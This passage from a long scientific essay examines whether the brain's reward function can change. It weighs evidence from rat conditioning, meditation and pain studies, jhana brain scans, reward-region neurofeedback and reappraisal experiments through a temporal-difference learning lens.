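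Rigoli would describe some of this evidence differently. He defines the reward function as the set of values that a decision-maker attaches to outcomes, and says that learning can add to it. He cites an experiment in which rats learned that a cue came before sugar, after which the experimenters paired the sugar with illness. The rats still pressed a lever to see the cue, so Rigoli concludes that the cue had become valuable in itself. But a value function would produce the same behaviour. Once it has stored a high value for the cue, a lever press that brings up the cue produces a positive temporal-difference error, even if the cue brings no reward and the sugar has lost its appeal. So what Rigoli calls an acquired reward can be a stored prediction that was not updated after the sugar was paired with illness.

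One result of the salt experiment hints at a more lasting change. Five days after the test in which the salt-deprived rats approached the lever, their sodium was back to normal, but their dislike of the lever had only partly returned. A permanent change in the reward function could explain this, but so could ordinary learning, because by then the rats had experienced the lever followed by salt that tasted good.

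In homeostatic reinforcement learning, the set points are part of the reward rule. Keramati and Gutkin treat them as products of evolution, but if experience could move a set point, the mapping would change, and the same meal in the same body would earn a different reward. Suppose an animal is 4 units below its energy set point, so that the meal in the table earns 16. Raising the set point by 2 units would leave it 6 units short, and the meal would earn 32. Someone who observed only the animal's appetite could not tell whether its set point had risen or it had used up 2 more units of energy. To establish that learning had changed the rule, researchers would have to measure the body's energy directly and show that the same food had become more rewarding at the same energy level.

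## Meditation, pain and self-generated pleasure

Hunger changes how pleasant food is by changing the body, but meditators say they can change how good or bad things feel without food, drugs or placebos. Meditation is a family of exercises in directing attention. People can start and stop it on request, so researchers can test its effect on pain while keeping the heat on a person's skin constant. Two reported effects are relevant to the reward function: pain bothers meditators less, and some can produce intense pleasure while sitting still with their eyes closed.

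### What meditators do

In focused attention, the meditator chooses one object, usually the breath, and returns to it whenever the mind wanders. This could relieve pain just by drawing attention away from it, which would be an input change. In open monitoring, the meditator chooses no object and notices whatever comes up, including the pain, without judging it or trying to get rid of it. Because the meditator is attending to the pain, distraction is a poor explanation for any relief. Mindfulness courses often mix the two. Students watch the breath, and when a thought or sensation interrupts, they acknowledge it without judgement and return to the breath.

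Jhana is a series of eight states of deep absorption that Buddhists first described more than 2,000 years ago. Meditators start by focusing on the breath. *Case Study of Ecstatic Meditation* (Hagerty, Isaacs and colleagues, 2013) says practitioners report strong bodily pleasure in the first jhana, which begins once their concentration is steady enough. The second brings joy with less bodily pleasure, the third contentment, and the fourth equanimity. The other four, with names such as "infinite space" and "nothingness", are more abstract. Awareness of the surroundings fades as meditators move through the series.

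### Four days of training against a placebo cream

Fadel Zeidan's group has run many of the experiments on meditation and pain. Zeidan, Emerson and colleagues (2015), in *Mindfulness Meditation-Based Pain Relief Employs Different Neural Mechanisms Than Placebo*, randomly assigned 75 people who had never meditated to four kinds of training, each lasting four days. One group learned to attend to the breath and to treat sensations as fleeting, without evaluating them. A second group received placebo conditioning, in which experimenters applied a fake lidocaine cream and secretly lowered the heat. A sham meditation group believed they were learning mindfulness, but their instructor only asked them to take a deep breath every two or three minutes. The rest listened to an audiobook about the natural history of an English village.

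In the last session, everyone rated painful heat (49 °C) on the calf, first at rest and then while meditating, after the cream, or with eyes closed. They rated intensity and unpleasantness separately. The experimenters explained the difference by comparing pain to the sound of a radio and intensity to its loudness.

| Group | Change in intensity | Change in unpleasantness |
|---|---|---|
| Mindfulness | −27% | −44% |
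| Placebo cream | −11% | −13% |
| Sham meditation | −8% | −27% |
| Audiobook | +14% | +18% |

Mindfulness lowered both ratings more than the cream or the sham did, though the difference from the sham in unpleasantness was only just significant (p = 0.043), with 17 people in one group and 20 in the other. Slower breathing may explain part of the effect. Breathing slowed from about 17 breaths a minute to 9 in the mindfulness group and 11 in the sham group, and people in the sham group whose breathing slowed more had more relief. Slow breathing could make pain less unpleasant by calming the body, which would be a state change.

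The sham meditation controlled for the belief that one is meditating, but not for all expectations about its effects. The mindfulness group had learned that sensations pass and need no reaction, so they had a clearer idea than the sham group of how meditation was supposed to help with a burn. *Neurobiological Aspects of Mindfulness in Pain Autoregulation* describes a randomised trial in which the trainers tried to avoid this problem by never using the word "pain" and leaving participants to make the connection themselves. The training did not increase pain tolerance. This suggests that expectation contributes to the relief in other studies, but it does not show that expectation accounts for all of it, because how much pain people will endure is a different measure from how bad they say it is.

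The percentages in Zeidan's experiment compare each person's ratings during meditation with their ratings at rest earlier in the same session. Both sets of ratings came after all four days of training. The training had taught people a skill they could use at will, and the relief appeared when they used it. A mapping change would have lowered the ratings at rest as well. A temporary setting that reduces the weight given to pain belongs in the internal state, h, for the same reason that LeCun's adjustable weights do.

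### Whether meditation weakens the incoming signal

Zeidan and colleagues also scanned the participants' brains. Pain relief from meditation was associated with more activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, which helps assess value, and in parts of the anterior cingulate cortex and the insula. Relief from the placebo cream was associated with more activity in a different prefrontal area and less in a region that processes touch. Meditation therefore seems to work differently from a placebo, but the pattern of active regions does not show whether less of the pain signal reached the brain.

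The NPS, the brain-scan pattern that tracks nociceptive input, is a better guide to that. *Mindfulness meditation and placebo modulate distinct multivariate neural signatures to reduce pain* (2024) used such patterns to compare meditation with placebo. Meditation lowered the NPS, while the placebo cream and sham meditation did not, according to UC San Diego's *Brain scans reveal that mindfulness meditation for pain is not a placebo*. The cream's lack of effect on the NPS agrees with the large placebo studies.

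The meditation result needs more caution. NCCIH's *Mindfulness meditation and placebo modulate different brain patterns to reduce pain* explains that the researchers combined two existing datasets. One appears to be the 2015 study, whose scans measured blood flow. Slow, deep breathing can reduce blood flow throughout the brain, and during meditation it fell by 23%, compared with 9% during sham meditation. Zeidan's group corrected for this in 2015, but any remaining effect could shrink the difference between painful and neutral heat and look like a weaker pain signal.

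*Neural Signatures of Pain Modulation in Short-Term and Long-Term Mindfulness Training* reports an independent trial with a different scanning method and a longer course. The researchers randomly assigned healthy beginners to eight weeks of mindfulness-based stress reduction, a matched health course without meditation, or a waiting list, and analysed 91 of them. The NPS fell after the mindfulness course compared with the health course (d = −0.43, p = 0.050), and changes in breathing did not account for the drop. The difference from the waiting list was in the same direction but weaker (d = −0.36, p = 0.096).

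Yet pain unpleasantness fell by similar amounts after the mindfulness course and the health course (d = 0.04 for the difference). If the mindfulness course weakened the incoming signal, the students did not notice any extra benefit. Their relief could have come from things the courses shared, such as a supportive group and the expectation of improvement.

### Conflicting results with naloxone

Studies conflict on whether meditation relieves pain through the same descending pathway as opioid-based placebo relief. If it does, naloxone, an opioid blocker, should block the relief. Zeidan's group reported in 2016 that meditation reduced pain intensity and unpleasantness about as much with naloxone as with salt water, according to the abstract quoted in MindBlog's *Endogenous opioids are not involved in meditation based pain relief* (2016). In the same year, Sharon and colleagues found that an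 opioid blocker reversed the relief, according to Natural Health Research's *Mindfulness meditation mitigates pain through endogenous opioid pathways*. May and colleagues (2018) found that naloxone made the relief stronger in experienced meditators, as reviewed in *Mechanism of Action of Mindfulness-Based Interventions for Pain Relief*.

Sex may explain part of the conflict. *Self-regulated analgesia in males but not females is mediated by endogenous opioids* (Dean, Reyes and colleagues, 2024) pooled two trials from Zeidan's group, one with healthy volunteers and one with people who had chronic back pain. Both trials had originally found that the relief did not depend on opioids. The 98 participants learned real or sham mindfulness, then meditated during painful heat on two days, once with naloxone and once with saline. The average falls in pain intensity, on a 0–10 scale, were as follows.

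| | With salt water | With naloxone |
|---|---|---|
| Men, mindfulness | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| Women, mindfulness | 0.64 | 0.99 |
| Men, sham | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Women, sham | 0.09 | 0.22 |

Naloxone removed most of the pain relief that men got from mindfulness but none of the relief that women got. Averaged over both sexes, relief fell only from 0.82 to 0.58, which a trial of ordinary size could easily miss. Studies with different proportions of men could therefore reach opposite conclusions without any of them being wrong.

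But the evidence for this explanation is weak. The researchers had registered both trials to test for opioid involvement in general, not for a difference between the sexes, and the key statistical test only just reached significance (p = 0.04). When Dean and colleagues combined real and sham meditation, the women's relief with salt water was not significant (p = 0.08), so naloxone had little relief to block. Sex alone also does not explain why May and colleagues found that naloxone increased relief.

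Expectation is another possible explanation. If a study leads people to expect relief, part of their relief may be an ordinary placebo effect, which naloxone would remove. But in the pooled data, naloxone reduced men's relief much more in the mindfulness group than in the sham group, whose members also believed they were meditating. The groups were small, so this difference could be due to chance.

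Even if the question were settled, we would learn little about the reward function, because the naloxone test does not show where the opioids act, and Dean and colleagues analysed only ratings of intensity.

### Pain after years of practice

Experienced meditators often find pain less unpleasant without finding it less intense. In a study by Lutz and colleagues (2013), 14 meditators with more than 10,000 hours of training found heat less unpleasant than 14 novices did but rated it equally intense. *Altered Neural Activity Associated with Mindfulness during Nociception*, a review of brain-scanning studies, concludes that mindfulness practitioners reduce the unpleasantness of pain more consistently than its intensity. Some groups of meditators differ from non-meditators in both. In one experiment listed in the review, Zen meditators needed an average of 49.9 °C to feel moderate pain, compared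 with 47.9 °C for non-meditators.

The eight-week trial's researchers also tested 30 people with at least three years of practice and several retreats. On a 20-point scale, these meditators rated the heat 1.6 points less intense and 3.6 points less unpleasant than beginners did. Their NPS scores were not reliably lower (d = −0.14). A change in the mapping from pain signal to unpleasantness would produce this pattern.

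Several other explanations also fit these results. The experimenters first set the heat to a level each person rated 14 out of 20, and the meditators tolerated about the same temperatures as the beginners. Their ratings differed only later, in the scanner, so the meditators may have been using a skill during the task rather than finding heat less unpleasant in general.

Their predictions may also have differed. Lutz and colleagues found less activity before the heat arrived in brain areas associated with anxiety, and in one of these areas activity was lowest in the people who had practised most. If less dread lowered their ratings, that would be a change in prediction.

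Some of the difference could be in how meditators rate pain rather than in how it feels to them. Meditators value equanimity, so they might feel they had failed if they rated the pain as very unpleasant. If the long-term meditators really evaluated the pain differently, they should probably have had lower scores than the beginners on the SIIPS, which tracks influences on pain beyond the stimulus, but they did not (d = 0.13). Among the long-term meditators, those with more hours of retreat did have lower SIIPS scores, though hours of daily practice showed no such relationship. The paper reports the correlation with retreat hours as −0.65, but its test statistic implies about −0.41.

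This kind of comparison also cannot show that practice caused any of the differences, because people who are less bothered by pain may find it easier to sit through long retreats. To find out, researchers would have to follow beginners for years, tracking those who quit as carefully as those who continued.

### Smaller prediction errors for fruit juice

If meditation makes people react less to pain, it might also make them react less to pleasure. Kirk and Montague (2015), in *Mindfulness meditation modulates reward prediction errors in a passive conditioning task*, scanned 28 Buddhist meditators and 30 non-meditators while giving them squirts of fruit juice. A yellow light came on six seconds before each squirt. After 45 pairings, the experimenters sometimes delivered the juice four seconds late. A person who has learned the timing should have a negative prediction error when the juice doesn't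 arrive on time and a positive one when it arrives late.

In the non-meditators, activity in the putamen, part of the striatum, changed at both moments. In the meditators, who had not been asked to meditate in the scanner, these changes were too small to detect at the usual threshold. The direct comparison between the groups was weaker evidence because it showed a difference only in the left putamen, and only when the analysis was restricted to that region. When juice arrived, the meditators also had more activity in the posterior insula, which represents the state of the body.

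The formula for temporal-difference error helps interpret this. If the juice has a reward of r and the person has learned to predict it with strength V, juice that arrives on time gives an error of r − V. Juice that arrives late, after the prediction has lapsed, gives an error of r, which is larger by V. When the juice fails to arrive on time, the error is −V. Both differences that Kirk and Montague measured therefore depend directly on the prediction and not on the reward.

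A smaller reward would eventually train a smaller prediction, so the meditators might have predicted the juice less strongly because it rewarded them less. But during the first 23 squirts, before anyone had learned much about the light, the juice produced similar activity in the putamen in both groups. This suggests that the groups differed in prediction rather than reward, with the meditators predicting the juice less strongly. Kirk and Montague similarly suggest that people who attend to the present may think less about what comes next, which would make their value function flatter.

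In the non-meditators, putamen activity apparently rose when the juice failed to arrive, which does not fit a δ signal because δ is negative at that moment. The region may have been signalling surprise of any kind. The study also compared existing groups, so the meditators may have differed from the non-meditators before they began meditating.

### Scanning people in jhana

Hagerty and colleagues scanned one 53-year-old man who had meditated for about 6,000 hours over 17 years. He moved from rest to concentrating on his breath and then through the second to fifth jhanas, staying in each state for about two minutes and signalling each transition with his finger. He skipped the first jhana, which has the strongest bodily pleasure, because it made his head move too much for the scanner.

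Activity in the nucleus accumbens, which responds to food, sex, money and music, rose sharply in the second jhana. Areas that process sight, sound, touch and movement became less active, which is evidence against the idea that the meditator was rocking slightly or replaying a happy scene in his mind. In the third jhana, which practitioners describe as equally joyful, accumbens activity returned almost to its resting level, and in the fifth it fell below that level.

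The researchers scanned each state only once and in a fixed order, so slow drift in the equipment or a passing distraction could have produced some of these differences. The link between accumbens activity and pleasure is also uncertain, because the activity may reflect prediction error more than reward. Suppose jhana gives a steady reward of 1 at each moment and the discount factor is 0.9. The predicted value of the state settles at 10, and the prediction error is then 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0. If accumbens activity reflects this error, it would rise on entering jhana and fade as the prediction became accurate, even if the pleasure never diminished.

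Anticipation may also play a part in another kind of religious feeling. Ferguson, Nielsen and colleagues (2016), in *Reward, salience, and attentional networks are activated by religious experience*, found that accumbens activity in 19 devout Mormons rose one to three seconds before their spiritual feelings peaked.

Later work on jhana has not confirmed a simple link between joy and the accumbens. Matthew Sacchet's group at Massachusetts General Hospital and Harvard Medical School uses scanners with a much stronger magnetic field, which show finer detail. One of the group's studies, *Dynamic brain states underlying advanced concentrative absorption meditation* (Treves, Yang and colleagues, 2025), recorded a single meditator going through the jhanas 27 times. It identified three recurring patterns of communication between brain regions. One pattern involved the accumbens, but none of the three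 tracked the meditator's ratings of joy.

The group then scanned 20 experienced practitioners during jhana and during two ordinary mental tasks, recalling the past week and counting down from 10,000 in fives (Yang, Potash and colleagues, 2025, *The neuroscience of highly stable, positive, and refined states of consciousness*). They measured how closely activity at each point in the brain matched activity at neighbouring points, an indirect index of local activity. By this measure, jhana lowered activity in the orbitofrontal cortex and in the substantia nigra, a midbrain region that contains dopamine neurons. By contrast, Hagerty and colleagues had found more activity in the middle part of the orbitofrontal cortex.

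The two studies used different measures and comparison conditions, so they do not directly contradict each other. But the larger one does not support the idea that jhana works by increasing activity throughout the reward system. The evidence that jhana is intensely pleasurable still comes mainly from practitioners' reports. These reports agree with each other, but most of the practitioners have also studied traditional descriptions of what each state should feel like.

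### Where the pleasure could come from

An unchanged reward function can produce pleasure without an outside stimulus, because the brain can produce the description z itself, as LeCun's agent does whenever it plans. On this view, a jhana practitioner has learned to produce an internal description to which the reward function has always assigned a high value.

Hagerty and colleagues suggest that following the breath from moment to moment is a series of very short tasks, each of which can succeed and bring a small reward. Attention to that reward could strengthen it in a loop that new sights and sounds would normally interrupt. They also found that accumbens activity in the second jhana was moderate, although the man compared the feeling to getting exactly the birthday present he had most wished for. They suggest that a modest reward signal seems intense when the rest of the cortex is quiet.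 Either mechanism could work without a mapping change. Neither has been tested directly, and the regions they set out to examine did not include the insula, which might carry pleasant sensations from inside the body.

The speed of the change favours an internal input or a change of state. The man's brain activity shifted within 5 to 20 seconds of his signal that he was starting a transition, and practitioners return to ordinary experience afterwards. A lasting change in the reward function should persist after meditation and make some ordinary thing feel better or worse than before. Kirk and Montague's meditators had a normal early response to juice, which is weak evidence against such a general change, but they were not jhana specialists. A direct test would measure people's responses to the same sweet drink, outside meditation, before and after they learn jhana.

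Practitioners might also raise the reward signal directly, after the reward function has produced its output. The function would be unchanged but would no longer determine the signal while the state lasted. Existing scans cannot distinguish this from an internal input to the function, because nobody knows exactly where in the brain the function ends.

### Why practitioners do not stay in jhana all day

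An agent that maximises reward and can produce it at will should do little else. Practitioners meditate a lot, but not all the time. The 20 people in the study by Yang and colleagues had meditated for an average of about 20,500 hours over 17.4 years, or roughly three hours a day. The man whom Hagerty and colleagues scanned had averaged about one hour a day. These figures cover all kinds of meditation, so the time spent in jhana must be shorter.

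Addictive drugs also act on the reward system, but Hagerty and colleagues write that jhana meditators report the reverse of tolerance, reaching the same state faster and with less effort over the years. They also write that there are no reports of withdrawal when people stop. This evidence comes from practitioners' own accounts, and the researchers note that the low accumbens activity in the fifth jhana might be a sign of short-term tolerance.

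Jhana also takes long training, and it dims awareness of the outside world, so a practitioner cannot enjoy it while cooking or working. Hagerty and colleagues argue that evolution would have selected against any animal that could easily stimulate its own reward system, because it would neglect food, danger and mating. That could explain why jhana is difficult to learn, but not why people who have learned it end their meditation sessions.

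The pleasure of jhana may involve strong liking but little wanting. Practitioners usually move on from the intense pleasure of the first jhana to calmer states, which suggests that they are not simply maximising pleasure. *Mindfulness-induced endogenous theta stimulation occasions self-transcendence and inhibits addictive behavior* links blissful states in mindfulness meditation to less addictive behaviour. Jhana might also satisfy a need. If its reward came from relieving tension, an already calm person would gain little by continuing, much as a rat at its energy set point gains nothing from another meal.

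Selection bias in brain-scanning studies could make jhana look safer than it is. These studies recruit people who are healthy, organised and willing to interrupt their practice for a noisy scan, and people who had withdrawn from ordinary life because of jhana would be unlikely to volunteer. No published study seems to have followed people from their first jhana and recorded how often they returned to it, what they gave up to do so, and whether they found it hard to stop.

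## Biofeedback from the body and from the brain's reward regions

Meditators have to judge by feel whether a practice is working. In biofeedback, a sensor measures something in the body that people cannot normally observe, and a screen or tone shows the learner the reading as it changes. If the reading comes from a brain region that responds to reward, someone who learns to raise it may appear to control their own reward function.

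### The training loop

Suppose a person with frequent headaches wants to relax the muscles of the forehead. Electrodes on the skin pick up the muscles' electrical activity, and a computer turns it into a tone that gets lower as the muscles relax. The person tries various things, such as breathing out slowly or letting the jaw hang. Most have no effect, but occasionally the tone drops, and the person repeats whatever came just before. The falling tone serves as the reward in ordinary trial-and-error learning. After some sessions, the trainer switches off the tone and asks the person to relax the muscles again. This step, called a transfer test, shows whether the person has learned to do so without the feedback.

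A good experiment also gives some people sham feedback, such as a recording of someone else's readings. They use the same equipment and have similar reasons to expect a benefit, so any advantage of real feedback is more likely to come from controlling the signal.

Among pain conditions, biofeedback has the best evidence for headache. People with tension headaches usually learn to relax the muscles of the head and neck, and people with migraine often learn to warm their fingers. Both can make headaches less frequent, although general relaxation may account for much of the benefit. Heart-rate biofeedback, which typically teaches slow breathing, has weaker evidence. None of this requires a mapping change, because relaxing a sore muscle can remove a source of nociception (an input change) and slow breathing can calm the body (a state change).

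### Controlling the anterior cingulate during pain

Neurofeedback is biofeedback from the brain. In functional MRI neurofeedback, a person lies in a scanner and watches a display of activity in one brain region. The display lags the activity by about five seconds because blood flow responds slowly.

DeCharms and colleagues (2005), in *Control over Brain Activation and Pain Learned by Using Real-Time Functional MRI*, trained people to raise and lower activity in the rostral anterior cingulate cortex. Painful heat hurt more when they raised the activity and less when they lowered it. According to the review *Neurofeedback for Pain Management*, eight healthy people trained with real feedback and 28 others, in four comparison groups, trained without it, some of whom saw another person's recording or a signal from a different brain region. Eight patients with chronic pain also trained with real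 feedback and reported less pain afterwards, but the researchers compared them with only four patients, who had practised ordinary biofeedback.

The direction of the effect suggests that people probably changed the signal by turning their attention towards the heat or away from it, which was one of the strategies the researchers had proposed. This part of the cingulate can start the descending control that weakens pain signals, so if people had been working that pathway directly, raising the activity should have reduced their pain. Expectation could also have contributed, because people who see their own brain activity respond to their efforts have good reason to expect relief, and sham feedback may be less convincing.

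Later studies confirmed that people can learn to control these regions, but the effect on pain is less certain. In *Self-Regulation of Brain Activity in Patients with Postherpetic Neuralgia*, a double-blind randomised study of people with nerve pain after shingles, six of the eight patients who had real feedback learned to control the same part of the cingulate. In *Neurofeedback of the difference in activation of the anterior cingulate cortex*, Rance, Ruttorf and colleagues (2014) trained ten people to separate the activity of two regions that usually respond to pain together. During painful shocks, the participants learned to make the cingulate more active than the posterior insula, and to do the reverse. In *Comparison of anterior cingulate vs. insular cortex as targets*, Emmert, Breimhorst and colleagues (2014) assigned 14 people to each target region. The study had no sham group, so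 it can show which target works better but cannot separate the effect of either from expectation.

The clearest negative result comes from *Cortical networks underlying successful control of nociceptive processing using real-time fMRI*. Participants raised and lowered activity in the cingulate and the insula during painful stimulation, but their pain ratings did not change, and those who controlled the regions better did not report a larger effect on pain. The cingulate is also involved in attention and effort, and a scan measures the combined activity of neurons with different functions. A person may therefore change this combined activity without affecting whatever makes pain unpleasant.

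### Training the dopamine midbrain and the nucleus accumbens

Most of the brain's dopamine neurons are in two neighbouring parts of the midbrain, the ventral tegmental area (VTA) and the substantia nigra. In *Neurofeedback-mediated self-regulation of the dopaminergic midbrain* (2013), Sulzer, Sitaram and colleagues had 32 men imagine rewarding scenes while the height of a smiley on a screen showed the activity of these regions. The smiley rose with the activity for 15 of the men, but the other 17 got inverted feedback, so it fell as the activity rose. Both groups could already raise the activity by imagining scenes before they saw any feedback. Control improved only in the men who got true feedback.

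*Self-regulation of the dopaminergic reward circuit in cocaine users* (Kirschner, Sladky and colleagues, 2018) used the same method with 22 cocaine users and 28 people who did not use the drug. Participants alternated between 20 seconds of imagining rewards other than drugs and 20 seconds of a dull task such as mental arithmetic. Both groups could activate the midbrain without feedback, though cocaine users with more obsessive thoughts about the drug were less able to do so. The smiley feedback increased the activity while it was on the screen, but once it was removed, participants did no better than before training.

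Hellrung, Kirschner and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of individual differences in neurofeedback training illuminates successful self-regulation*, pooled data from 59 of the participants in these two studies, none of them cocaine users. They compared how well each person could raise midbrain activity before and after training, both times without the display. The average change was close to zero with true feedback (0.01 in one study and −0.02 in the other) and with inverted feedback (−0.05), but individuals differed widely. With true feedback, people who improved more during training also tended to do better afterwards (a correlation of 0.62), so a minority may have learned a lasting skill even though the average barely changed.

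MacInnes, Dickerson, Chen and Adcock (2016), in *Cognitive Neurostimulation*, did find that people could still control activity in the ventral tegmental area (VTA) after feedback ended. *Temporal structure of learning to regulate ventral tegmental area* (Hakimi, MacInnes and colleagues, 2018) describes the procedure for the 19 people who had real VTA feedback. In some 20-second trials they tried to feel motivated, using encouraging phrases, images or memories. In others they counted backwards from 300 in fours. They did five trials of each kind without feedback, 15 of each in training, and five more of each without feedback. During training, an on-screen thermometer showed VTA activity whenever they were trying to raise it. At the start they could not reliably raise the activity, according to Duke Today's *Self-Motivation Can Help Tune Your Brain* (2016). After training they could, even without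 the thermometer, and the comparison groups could not. The researchers did not test whether the training changed behaviour.

Hellrung and colleagues suggest that different instructions may partly explain why only this study found lasting control in the group as a whole. Participants in the two smiley studies also had less room for improvement, because they could already raise midbrain activity on their first attempt.

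The nucleus accumbens receives much of the VTA's dopamine. Greer and colleagues (2014), in *Control of nucleus accumbens activity with neurofeedback*, showed that people could learn to control this activity during feedback, but did not find that the improvement lasted. *Improving motivation through real-time fMRI based self-regulation of the nucleus accumbens* reports two training sessions with 24 female postgraduates, of whom 19 had real feedback and five had sham feedback. Fourteen of the 19 gained control in at least one session, and these learners did better on tests of motivation afterwards. The sham group showed no such improvement, but five people are too few for a useful comparison. The learners' advantage over the non-learners is also weak evidence, because learning was not randomly assigned and students who were more motivated to begin with may have done better at both the training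 and the tests.

| Study | Region | Real feedback | Comparison | Did control outlast the display? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sulzer and colleagues | VTA and substantia nigra | 15 | 17 with inverted feedback | Not on average |
| Kirschner and colleagues | VTA and substantia nigra | 22 cocaine users, 28 others | No sham group | Not on average |
| MacInnes and colleagues | VTA | 19 | False feedback or none | Yes |
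| Greer and colleagues | Nucleus accumbens | — | — | No |
| *Improving motivation* | Nucleus accumbens | 19 | 5 with sham feedback | No test without the display |

People may learn to control activity in a reward region without changing what they want. *Real-Time fMRI Neurofeedback Modulation of Dopaminergic Midbrain Activity in Young Adults* describes a randomised trial that trained people at risk of gaming addiction to lower activity in their ventral tegmental area. Those given real feedback lowered it more than those given sham feedback (p = 0.02). Craving fell in both groups, with no significant difference between them (p = 0.10).

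### Trained reward activity and the response to a vaccine

The largest of these experiments tested whether training the reward system could affect the rest of the body. In mice, artificially activating dopamine neurons in the VTA strengthens some immune responses. In *Upregulation of reward mesolimbic activity and immune response to vaccination*, Lubianiker, Koren and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 85 healthy people to three groups: 34 received feedback from the VTA and the nucleus accumbens together, 34 received feedback from brain networks unrelated to reward, and 17 had no training. Everyone then received a hepatitis B vaccine, and the researchers measured their blood antibodies two and four weeks later.

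VTA activity rose over the sessions in both feedback groups, but not significantly more in the group training it. Antibody levels did not differ between the three groups. Across both feedback groups, however, people whose VTA activity rose more had a larger increase in antibodies (r = 0.31, p = 0.018). This correlation accounts for about 10% of the variation between people.

The groups did not differ in VTA activity or antibody response, so random assignment cannot show that VTA activity caused the antibody response. The correlation between them could have some other cause, such as better sleep or health in the people who trained well. An earlier version of the paper, *Upregulation of Reward Mesolimbic Activity via fMRI-Neurofeedback Improves Vaccination Efficiency in Humans* (2024), describes in more detail how the researchers tried to rule out other explanations. They found no link between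 antibodies and several measures of motivation. They also found no significant link between antibodies and how well the comparison group controlled its own target regions (r = 0.11), and concluded that general success at the task was not responsible. But that result comes from only 30 people, and its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.26 to 0.45, so the true correlation could be as strong as the one for the VTA.

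*Placebo effect influences vaccine responses* (2026), a commentary in *Nature Medicine*, calls the trial direct human evidence that the placebo effect can shape the antibody response. This overstates the result, because the trial gave no one a placebo treatment and found no difference between its groups. If a later trial establishes a causal link, it will show that expectation can alter the body, as in the animals that learned to warm themselves before an injection of alcohol. That could happen without any change in the reward function.

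### How people raise the signal

In most of these studies, the researchers told people to raise the activity by imagining something good. Hellrung and colleagues list tasty food, achievements, time with friends and family, and romance among the suggestions in the two smiley studies. NIDA's *Voluntary Control of Brain Reward Circuitry* reports that romantic or sexual imagery worked best for the men in the study by Sulzer and colleagues. The accumbens trainees thought about good things they expected in the next three months. In Scientific American's *Training the Brain's Motivation Center*, a participant in the Duke research writes that the bar on the screen jumped as they imagined winning a race.

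The vaccine trial is more informative because its instructions did not favour rewarding thoughts. Participants listed their own strategies, chose one before each attempt, and later described it on a questionnaire. In the final session, people with high VTA activity used strategies involving positive expectation more often than people with low activity. The link was weak, and the researchers treated the analysis as exploratory. High activity in the accumbens was associated with strategies that had different themes, including love, other people and calm.

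As with jhana, an unchanged reward function could be responding to a description, z, that the brain has produced itself. The VTA's activity may also reflect prediction error more than reward. Suppose that a person at rest expects nothing in particular, so that V is 0, and then imagines a scene to which the value function has long given a value of 10. With a discount of 0.9 and no actual reward, the error is

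δ = 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9.

The scan would show a burst of activity even though the functions R and V have not changed. If the person is still imagining the same scene at the next moment, the error is 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1, so on this account they would need a series of new or improving images to keep the signal high for 20 seconds. Blood flow responds slowly, so separate bursts would look like steady activity.

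The training, then, probably teaches people which thoughts work. This changes their policy for choosing what to think about and their predictions of how each thought will affect the display. As with jhana, a test for a mapping change would compare how much trained and sham-trained people like the same real reward when neither group is trying to control anything. The gaming trial came closest to this when it measured the VTA's response to pictures or other cues related to games. The response fell somewhat more after real feedback, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.06), and the response to a cue reflects what a person predicts rather than how good the game feels.

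### The display is rewarding too

A smiley shown as feedback has no value to someone who doesn't know what it means. People work for it because they want to succeed, please the researcher or earn money, and those motives come from their existing reward function. *Conducting Decoded Neurofeedback Studies* describes a method that makes the incentive explicit by paying participants when a computer detects a particular pattern in their brain activity.

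The reward system responds to success at neurofeedback even when the feedback comes from another brain region. In *Social reward improves the voluntary control over localized brain activity*, people who received feedback from the anterior cingulate showed more activity in the caudate, a part of the striatum, than they did while counting backwards. A socially rewarding display raised it further. *Success and failure of controlling the real-time functional magnetic resonance imaging neurofeedback signal are reflected in the striatum* reports that activity in the front of the striatum was higher in people who controlled their feedback better. This response to success may also explain why VTA activity rose in both feedback groups of the vaccine trial. Participants in that trial saw a score only after each attempt, but they could look forward to a good one while trying.

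When the display shows activity in the reward system, pleasure at succeeding can raise the activity being measured. Let a be the activity that imagery produces by itself, and let each unit of displayed activity add b more units because the person is pleased to see it. The total, A, then settles where A = a + bA, which gives A = a / (1 − b). If a is 1 and b is 0.2, the activity rises to 1.25. Inverted feedback lowers the total, because the person sees the smiley fall whenever the activity rises. A is then a / (1 + b), or about 0.83. Without a display, activity returns to 1 in both groups.

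This model reproduces the pattern in the two smiley studies, where true feedback raised midbrain activity, inverted feedback did not, and the average advantage disappeared when the display was removed. The model involves no learning, so better performance during feedback is poor evidence that people have gained control of their reward system. But it cannot explain what MacInnes and colleagues found after they removed the thermometer. Their participants had apparently learned something, most likely which of their own thoughts they found motivating.

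## Reinterpreting pain, craving and expected reward

People in the neurofeedback studies mostly raised activity in reward regions by imagining something good. People can also change their response to something actually present, through cognitive reappraisal. *Emotion regulation capacity lacks a shared neural signature* (Sicorello, Zaehringer and colleagues, 2026) defines reappraisal as changing how one thinks about a situation to alter its emotional impact. For example, a patient in a dentist's chair might treat the vibration of the drill as a sign that the toothache will soon be over.

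Reappraisal differs from distraction, such as counting ceiling tiles, and from suppressing expression, such as keeping a straight face. Ochsner (2008) describes evidence that people who hide their disgust at a film feel just as disgusted, while their bodily arousal may increase. Distraction is an input change and suppression is a report change, but reappraisal is harder to classify. If the description z includes what a situation means as well as how it feels, a new interpretation is a new input to the reward function. If the reward function receives only raw sensation, reappraisal must act on something else, such as the internal state, the prediction of what comes next or the reward function itself.

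In the standard model, parts of the prefrontal cortex maintain the new interpretation and change the response of regions that register how good or bad something is. Researchers usually look for less activity in the amygdala when people reinterpret unpleasant pictures, and in the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, when they reinterpret rewards. Kevin Ochsner, the senior researcher on an influential study of craving, summarized this as "The frontal lobe comes on, the striatum goes off" in Live Science's *Smokers' Brains Can Control Cravings*.

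### Changing pain without changing the pain signal

Woo, Roy and colleagues (2015), in *Distinct Brain Systems Mediate the Effects of Nociceptive Input and Self-Regulation*, independently varied the heat on people's skin and how they thought about it. Their 33 volunteers felt heat on the forearm at six temperatures between 44.3 and 49.3 °C, for about 12 seconds each time, and rated it on a 100-point scale. Most of the time they just felt the heat. In one run of ten stimuli, they tried to make it more painful by picturing their skin sizzling against glowing metal. In another run of ten, they tried to make it less painful by concentrating on the pleasant warmth, like a blanket on a cold day, and imagining the pain fading as the arm went numb. They had no training session beforehand.

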